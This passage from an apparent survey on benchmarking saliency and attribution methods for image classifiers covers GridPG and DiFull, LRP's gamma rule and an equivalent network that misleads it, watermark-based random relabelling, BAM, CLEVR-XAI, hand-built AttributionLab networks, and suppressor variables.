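On VGG19, Integrated Gradients at the input, smoothed with $K = 257$, scored higher on GridPG than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though Integrated Gradients explained the whole network. Smoothing also beat SmoothGrad, except for Input×Gradient on ResNet18. The DiFull scores fell slightly because the filter pushed some attribution over the border. The filter's standard deviation is already 32 pixels at $K = 129$, so smoothing improves localization but removes most of the fine detail.

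The next table gives the rank correlation between each method's GridPG scores at the input and Grad-CAM's at the last layer, before and after smoothing with $K = 129$. The numbers come from the 2022 supplement and the longer study.

| Network | Batch normalization | Integrated Gradients | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | no | 0.34 → 0.80 | 0.27 → 0.44 |
| VGG19 | no | 0.30 → 0.78 | 0.20 → 0.41 |
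| ResNet18 | yes | 0.18 → 0.63 | 0.14 → 0.13 |
| ResNet152 | yes | 0.16 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.16 |

Smoothing hardly helps Input×Gradient on the ResNets. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalization, which subtracts an average from each feature, so a feature's sign no longer shows whether it is evidence for the class. That information moves into the layer's bias. To test this explanation, they smoothed Input×Gradient maps of VGG networks with batch normalization and again found no systematic improvement. This is fairly good evidence for the explanation, because adding batch normalization leaves the basic design of the VGG network unchanged.

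To see why the bias matters, suppose a feature has a value of 14 on the sheep and 11 on the piano, and the network adds a bias of −10 and applies a ReLU. The results are 4 and 1, so the sheep contributes 80% of the total. The derivative is 1 in both places, so Input×Gradient gives 14 and 11, which is only 56% for the sheep. Smoothing would not correct this. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 4 and 1, because its scores must add up to the change in the output. That may be why smoothing still works for it on the ResNets.

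### Aggregate maps

Papers often illustrate a method with a few handpicked maps. In a grid test, the correct cell can always be in the same corner, so an average of thousands of maps still shows where the attribution falls. Rao and colleagues sort a method's maps for the top left cell from best to worst score and average them within six groups: the top 2%, the next 3%, two middle groups of 45% each, the next 3% and the bottom 2%. They call the result AggAtt. The extreme groups are small because most methods behave consistently except on their best and worst grids.

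In DiFull, the average maps for Grad-CAM show attribution in the two corners with the repeated class. The average maps for RISE are well localized for the better half of its maps and noisy for the rest, a difference that a median score would hide. In GridPG, the worst maps of Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient at the last layer often highlight features in other cells that resemble the target class. Highlighting these features may be correct, as in the example with two dogs.

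### LRP and the weight of positive contributions

LRP had the best overall results in the longer study, but LRP is a family of rules, and the score depends on which ones the experimenter chooses. For most convolutional layers the team compared versions of the γ-rule. If neuron $k$ has relevance $R_k$, the rule gives neuron $j$ in the layer below

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^{+})}{\sum_i a_i\,(w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^{+})}\,R_k$$

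where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to $k$, and $w_{jk}^{+}$ is that weight, or zero if it is negative. A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to positive contributions.

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of +3 and −2. The rule divides the relevance as follows:

| γ | Share of the +3 input | Share of the −2 input |
|---|---|---|
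| 0 | 3.00 | −2.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.14 | −1.14 |
| ∞ | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With $\gamma = 0$, a relevance of 1 splits into a large positive and a large negative share, and this can repeat at every layer. The result is close to Input×Gradient and similarly noisy. With an infinite $\gamma$, known as the $z^+$-rule, relevance never changes sign.

Rao and colleagues tested LRP with $\gamma$ set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.25 and infinity on VGG19 and ResNet152. With values up to 0.01, LRP localized poorly on GridPG, especially at the input, while with higher values it localized well at all three depths. Their explanation is that LRP localizes well at the last layer for any $\gamma$, and if the sign of the relevance doesn't change on the way down to the input, the map there keeps most of the last layer's distribution.

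The high score is less impressive because the method reaches the input partly by leaving out negative contributions in the intermediate layers, which the network used to calculate its output. Rao and colleagues recognize this and suggest finding a better way to include the negative contributions.

A high $\gamma$ isn't always an advantage either. *Playing the network backward* tests whether the peak lies on the object's mask, and compares LRP-γ with LRP-ε, which treats positive and negative contributions equally. LRP-γ scored higher on ResNet-50 (0.842 against 0.775) but lower on VGG-16 (0.692 against 0.832). On the common grid of coarse cells, the VGG-16 scores were almost equal, at 0.908 and 0.906. These tests used ordinary photographs, where a method does not have to distinguish between four classes.

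How the network's last layer is trained can matter as much as the choice of rule. *How to Probe*, another paper from Schiele's group, shows this with two last layers that differ only by a vector $\Delta w$ added to the weights of every class. For an image with features $a$, this adds $\Delta w^{T} a$ to every logit, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In the paper's example, LRP scored 65.7% on GridPG with one layer and 11.9% with the other.

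The logit that LRP was explaining did change, so this is not necessarily a fault in LRP. It does show that standard training, which depends only on the probabilities, leaves the logits partly undetermined. Training with binary cross-entropy, which penalizes each class's logit separately, removes this freedom. Retraining only the last layer of a ResNet-50 this way raised LRP's GridPG score from 52% to 92% for a backbone trained with DINO, and from 19% to 51% for one trained with CLIP. Changing the classifier alone can therefore shift a method's GridPG score by 40 points.

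### An equivalent network that misleads LRP

LRP's near-perfect DiFull score also depends on how the network is implemented. Sundararajan and colleagues had criticized LRP because it can give different maps for two networks that always produce the same output. Rao and colleagues use this weakness in their supplement to make LRP assign attribution to pixels that have no influence on the output.

An extra layer is inserted between the last feature maps and the classification head. Most of its neurons pass on the values from the connected cell, so the head can do the same calculation as before. Two further neurons collect the activations from all the disconnected cells, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. The head adds the two, so they cancel exactly.

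As an invented example, suppose the connected cell contributes 10 to the logit and the disconnected activations add up to 90. The new network calculates

$$10 + 90 - 90 = 10$$

The output is the same as before for every input, so the other three photographs still have no effect on it. But the $z^+$-rule ignores the −90 and divides the relevance between the two positive terms. The connected cell gets 10% and the disconnected cells get 90%, so the DiFull score falls from 1 to 0.1. In the team's example with VGG19, almost all the attribution moved to the disconnected cells. Input×Gradient would give the disconnected cells no attribution, because the derivatives of the two extra terms also cancel.

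The piano's activations do pass through the new network, so LRP's map could reasonably be read as showing the route the signals take. But DiFull is meant to test what the output depends on, and the map does not show that. LRP passed the original test because DiFull had removed every route from the piano to the sheep's classification head, so relevance had no path back to the piano.

A trained network is unlikely to contain two neurons that cancel perfectly, but partial cancellation can cause a similar error. Suppose a fence behind the sheep adds 50 to the "sheep" logit through one neuron and subtracts 49 through another, while the sheep adds 10. The fence's net effect is 1, but the $z^+$-rule gives it 50/60 of the relevance, or 83%. Because the fence and the sheep are in the same cell, LRP could make this error on every photograph and still score perfectly on DiFull.

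## References made by changing the training labels or data

DiFull can show that a saliency map assigns importance to pixels that have no influence, but it can't show that a map leaves out pixels the network relied on. To detect such omissions, an experimenter needs a feature that the network certainly uses. The experimenter can create this reliance by adding the feature to the training images and making the rest of each image useless for predicting the label.

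### Making the original content useless

Zhou, Booth and colleagues give a medical example of the problem in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. A cancer centre stamps the time on its X-rays, a general hospital does not, and the centre's patients have cancer more often. A classifier trained on images from both might rely on the stamp or on the tumours, so a map that ignores the stamp is not necessarily wrong.

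Their procedure makes the stamp necessary. For two classes, it works as follows:

1. Keep each image's label with probability $r$, and switch it otherwise.
2. Change part of each image in a way that depends on the new label, for example by adding a watermark to every image now labelled positive.
3. Train a network on the changed images and the new labels.
4. Compare its test accuracy with $\max(r, 1-r)$, the best accuracy that the original content alone allows.

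With $r = 0.8$, a network that recognised every original class perfectly but ignored the watermark would be right 80% of the time, so an accuracy of 95% would show that it also used the watermark. With $r = 0.5$, the new labels are coin flips, so the original content does not help predict them. If a network reaches 95%, its whole advantage over guessing must come from the watermark. The chance of guessing at least 190 of 200 test labels correctly is below $10^{-43}$, so luck is not a realistic explanation.

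The reference region has to include every place where a change could appear. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a network can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge. A map that highlights the empty edge is then correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the union of all regions that the changes could affect.

We can infer from accuracy what determined the network's decisions, but not everything that affected its logits. For example, a watermark might add 10 to the "positive" logit and dark plumage up to 2, with the network answering "positive" whenever the logit exceeds 5. The watermark would then determine every decision, but an accurate map of the logit could attribute a sixth of it to the plumage. Zhou and colleagues are therefore slightly too strict in expecting all the attribution to lie in the reference region.

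### How well the maps found the added feature

The team trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on photographs of two similar bird species with $r = 0.5$. For each network, they altered only the images with the positive label, using one of five changes: a watermark, a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours or a stripe of noisy pixels. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and the team calculated energy scores for these, using absolute values.

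Gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP were tested, and none consistently came close to 100%. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did best with an average of 69%. The reference regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a uniform map would have scored about 40%. By these averages, a pixel outside the region got about 30% as much attribution as one inside it.

The methods were often better at marking a watermark than the place where one was missing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and outputs "negative" when it detects none. Methods such as LIME, which hide parts of the image, can cover a watermark but cannot add one.

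The team also varied how visible the changes were, for example by using watermark text of 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP gave larger watermarks more attribution, while the other results showed no consistent trend. SHAP's result is discouraging because engineers most need saliency maps for artefacts that are hard to see.

When $r$ is above 0.5, the network can use both the bird and the added change, so there is no single correct division of the credit. Zhou and colleagues calculated a range of acceptable divisions by applying Shapley values to the network's accuracy. For a perfectly accurate network, the added change should get a share between $1.5 - r$ and 1, which is 70% to 100% when $r = 0.8$. Many maps fell outside the range. This is weaker evidence of error than the results at $r = 0.5$, because the calculation divides accuracy over a whole dataset, while a saliency map divides the output for one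 image.

They used the same procedure on beer reviews. After assigning labels at random, they changed every article in the positive reviews to "the" and every article in the negative reviews to "a". The network was right more than 97% of the time, so it must have used the articles. Some researchers treat a network's attention weights as a measure of each word's importance. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and got 10.3% of the attention, on average, over 11 training runs. However, an earlier part of this network passes information between words, so the network could get information about a "the" by attending to the "beer" after it. The experiment therefore shows that attention to a word is a poor measure of that word's importance, but it doesn't show that the attention mechanism ignored the articles.

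### One image, two networks

Another approach is to ask only whether a feature matters more to one network than to another. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, call their version BAM. They cut objects of ten classes out of COCO photographs and pasted them into scenes of ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 images, so the object gives no information about the scene, or the scene about the object. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same images. The accuracies, in percent, were:

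| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into scene | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| Object on grey background | 93.1 | 9.8 |
| Scene without object | 9.7 | 95.5 |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. The objects matter much more to the object network, so a good attribution method should assign them higher attribution in that network. Yang and Kim take the average attribution on the object's pixels in the object network and subtract the average in the scene network. An edge detector would produce the same map for both networks and score zero.

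Grad-CAM had the largest difference of the saliency methods. Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed and kept showing the object's edges. The gradient also had a small difference, but it did well on another test of whether a pasted object got less attribution in the scene network than the scenery it covered. A method's rank therefore depends on whether the experimenter compares two networks or two images.

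Yang and Kim also varied how useful an object is for identifying a scene. They pasted a dog into every image of a bamboo forest and into all the images of between zero and nine other scene classes. The dog identifies the scene if only bamboo forests contain it, but is useless if every class does. Removing the dog lowered the accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% in the first case, but only from 95% to 93% in the second. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog closely followed these drops in accuracy, while the attributions from the other saliency methods changed much less.

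Zhou and colleagues criticise BAM because nothing forces a scene network to use the dog, even when only one scene class has dogs, since the bamboo could be enough. The drop to 78% suggests that this network did use the dog, but it could have reached 97% without doing so. They also point out that a network may fail on an object with a grey background because the image is unfamiliar, not because the network doesn't use the object. Random relabelling avoids both problems, since no network can exceed the accuracy limit without using the added change.

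### Questions that select an object

In BAM, a different label requires a different network, whereas a single network that answers questions about images can have a different reference for each question. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* uses computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple solids on a plain grey surface. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the reference is a mask of that sphere. For a question about another object in the same scene, the reference is a mask of that object, so a method that highlights every object regardless of the question scores badly.

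No one has to draw the masks, because the software that generates each question also writes a short program that computes the answer, with steps such as "keep the spheres" and "find objects of the same size". For each of the 39,761 simple questions, the program leads to one object. The 100,000 complex questions involve counting, comparisons or positions, and several objects may be relevant. One example identifies a shiny sphere and asks about objects of the same size. The narrowest mask contains only the sphere, the next adds three other small objects, and the widest adds every shiny object that the program processed along the way. The benchmark provides all three masks because the objects such a question depends on can be defined in more than one way.

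The program computes the right answer, but the network may use a different procedure. To find the tiny cyan sphere, it might compare several objects, and that comparison could affect its output even though the program ends with one sphere. The plain surface removes many of the cues found in ordinary photographs, and frequent overlaps make it harder to recognise a shape by the empty space around it. These precautions make the masks more plausible as references but don't guarantee that the network follows the program.

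*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) similarly assumes that the network's evidence matches the labeled object. Its images show circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from *Where's Waldo?*. The background contains no information about the class, so the benchmark counts any attribution outside the shape as an error.

### Networks that use only part of a feature

A network might need only the corner of a square to distinguish it from a circle. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a network trained on two images, one with two rectangles and the other with two round objects. Each image had one object in the centre and a smaller one near the edge. The network classified both images correctly. It was still right when given only the objects near the edge, but it did no better than guessing when given only the central ones. A benchmark that required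 the map to cover both objects would have penalised a correct map.

Two training images are an extreme case, but many models can also be equally accurate on larger datasets while using different information. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. Random relabelling doesn't solve the problem either, because it proves only that the network uses something in the watermark's region, which might be a single letter.

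Zhang and colleagues therefore set the network's weights by hand. In their main test, the network counts the pixels of each colour in an image and names the most common one, ignoring the background. It first needs a way to recognise an exact colour value. For whole numbers, the function

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>N}$ from $I_{>N-1}$ therefore gives 1 only when $x = N$. To detect orange, with red, green and blue values of 255, 127 and 0, the network runs one such check on each value, adds the three results, subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU. The result is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers add up the matches for each colour, and the total is that colour's logit.

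Every orange pixel raises the "orange" logit by exactly 1, so they all deserve the same credit. For the probability of "orange", pixels of the other counted colours deserve negative credit because they lower it. This gives the experimenter a complete reference, including the sign of each pixel's credit.

The team scored each map by combining precision, the share of its attribution that lies on relevant pixels, with recall, which measures how fully it covers them. A method needed a combined score of at least 0.5 to pass. The main findings were:

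- DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, located the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.
- LIME passed when a modern segmentation model divided the image into patches, but failed with one of the older algorithms.
- Integrated Gradients and Occlusion passed when they used the true background colour as their baseline, but failed with black.
- Grad-CAM passed for positive evidence, although enlarging its coarse map lowered its precision.

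The result for black baselines depends on a deliberate design choice. The background is a very dark grey, with a value of 20 in each colour channel, and the team made the network respond unpredictably to any colour outside its list, including black. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline explains why the output differs from the output for a black image. Since this network responds to black, the method may be correct to attribute that difference to the grey background. The experiment is better evidence that the baseline matters than that the method miscalculates.

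The network's unpredictable response to unfamiliar colours also let the team check tests that alter images. They ranked eight attribution methods by their agreement with the known reference and again by their insertion scores. The rank correlation was 0.02, and it rose to 0.42 when they removed this response. For deletion scores, it rose from 0.47 to 0.61. Eight methods are too few for precise correlations, but the results support the concern that these tests partly measure how a network reacts to strange images.

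Setting the weights by hand gives certainty about them but makes the networks less realistic. The hand-built networks have as many layers as some trained ones, but they count pixels rather than recognise objects. Their colour checks are also unusual because the output has a sharp peak at the correct colour value. Every relevant pixel lies exactly on such a peak, where the derivative depends on a software convention. A gradient method could therefore fail here for a reason that rarely arises in a trained network. Zhang and colleagues present their test as a sanity check, which can raise doubts about a method but cannot guarantee that it is reliable.

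Other benchmarks also give the experimenter some control over how the model reasons. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs synthetic data with handcrafted models that each reason in a particular way, much as unit tests check separate parts of a program. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar control the complexity of a model's reasoning and report significant limitations in existing methods.

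### Features that must matter and regions that cannot

Adding a necessary feature tests whether a saliency method misses regions the network uses, while disconnecting a region tests whether the method highlights regions the network doesn't use. If a network exceeds the accuracy limit, it must be using the watermark, so a method that always leaves the watermark's region blank is wrong. But a map that highlights some of the bird could be right, because the logit may depend slightly on the bird. In the DiFull test from Rao and colleagues, highlighting a disconnected cell is always an error, but leaving part of the connected cell blank could be right.

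The guarantees also differ in scope. DiFull's holds for every pixel in the disconnected cells of every grid. The guarantee from random relabelling holds for a dataset as a whole. Let $u$ be the share of photographs for which adding or removing the watermark changes the network's decision. With $r = 0.5$, the network can be right on only half of the others, so its expected accuracy is at most

$$u + \frac{1-u}{2}$$

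An accuracy of 95% therefore requires $u$ to be at least 0.9. The network must use the watermark on at least 90% of the photographs, but we cannot determine which ones from the accuracy alone.

### A useful feature that is unrelated to the label

*Feature salience* (2026) describes training classifiers on photographs of cats and dogs under three conditions. A watermark was either correlated with the label, present but uninformative about it, or absent from the training images. The study compared five attribution methods on the same test images and concluded that their maps depend on a feature's visual prominence rather than its usefulness for the task.

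This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the maps to discover what predicts a label, but the maps may still describe the networks accurately. A network that has never seen a watermark can still respond to one, just as it can respond to a grey square in an Occlusion test. Whether the maps are wrong depends on whether the reference should record what affects this network's output or which features are statistically associated with the label.

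The two can differ even when a model is perfect. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use an example with two features. The label $z$ is 1 or −1, and $\eta$ is noise that has nothing to do with the label. The features are

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ exactly, so its weight of −1 on $x_2$ is correct. But $x_2$ on its own contains no information about the label. A feature like this, which helps only by removing noise from another feature, is called a suppressor variable.

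To see what different methods make of it, let $\eta$ be −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability. The best classifier that sees only $x_1$ is right two thirds of the time, and one that sees only $x_2$ is right half the time. Using both gives 100%. Now take a case with $z = 1$ and $\eta = -2$, so that $x_1 = -1$, $x_2 = -2$ and the output is 1. The methods give these scores:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
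| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients (baseline of zero) | −1 | 2 |
| Interventional Shapley values | −1 | 2 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

Shapley values need a rule for filling in features that are treated as unknown. The interventional version fills them in independently of the known features, and the conditional version uses values that usually occur with the known ones. In this case, $x_1 = -1$ is equally likely with either label, so the expected output given $x_1$ alone is zero. It is also zero given $x_2$ alone. The label can be determined only from both features together, so they receive equal credit. Pattern measures the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which is zero for $x_2$.

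Wilming and colleagues proved that the gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients, both of these versions of Shapley values and several other methods assign importance to the suppressor in a more general model with correlated noise. Ignoring the lower-ranked features would not solve this, because the suppressor's weight can be as large as the informative feature's. When the noise in the two features has a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the best linear model's weights are 0.70 for the informative feature and −0.71 for the suppressor.

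### The model or the data

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that users need any feature marked as important to be associated with the label. They give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model may use age to judge whether a patient's reading is unusual. A doctor who sees "age" marked as important could wrongly conclude that older patients are more likely to have the disease. In hiring, a model may give weight to a protected attribute either to exploit it or to remove its influence from another feature, and an attribution score does not distinguish between the two.

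A reference based on the data is also easier to make. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out that anyone who generates the data knows which features are related to the label, whatever a network later learns from them.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) uses a reference containing the features that influence the model's prediction, even if the model has learned a spurious relationship. An engineer needs this kind of reference to find out whether a network relies on a hospital's watermark.

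Much of the disagreement is about what it means to change a feature. If the noise $\eta$ changes in the world, both $x_1$ and $x_2$ change and the output stays the same. If someone edits only $x_2$ in the data file, the output changes by the same amount as $x_2$, in the opposite direction. Haufe and colleagues are thinking of the first kind of change when they question whether such a model "uses" the suppressor. Deletion tests make the second kind, so a method scores better on them if it marks $x_2$. Haufe and colleagues consider this a defect, but it is the correct result if the test is meant to measure what the model's function depends on.

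Their proposed criterion also has a problem, because it considers each feature separately. Suppose two switches are each on or off at random, and the label is positive when exactly one of them is on. Neither switch alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. So under the criterion, a method must not mark either switch as important. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers features one at a time and that interactions between features will need a clearer definition.

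The same dispute exists over Shapley values. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional one tests the model on combinations of values that never occur. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application, and use credit risk and biological discovery as contrasting examples. This seems right, so a benchmark has to specify whether its reference describes the model or the data. For a saliency map meant to explain a particular network, the reference should be what that network's output depends on.

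The distinction matters even for random relabelling with $r = 0.5$, where only the watermark predicts the label. White watermark text stands out less against a bright sky than against dark leaves, so a network might use the brightness of the surroundings to help detect the text. The sky would then be a suppressor. It is not associated with the label and lies outside the reference region, but an accurate saliency map would give it some credit, which the benchmark would count as an error.
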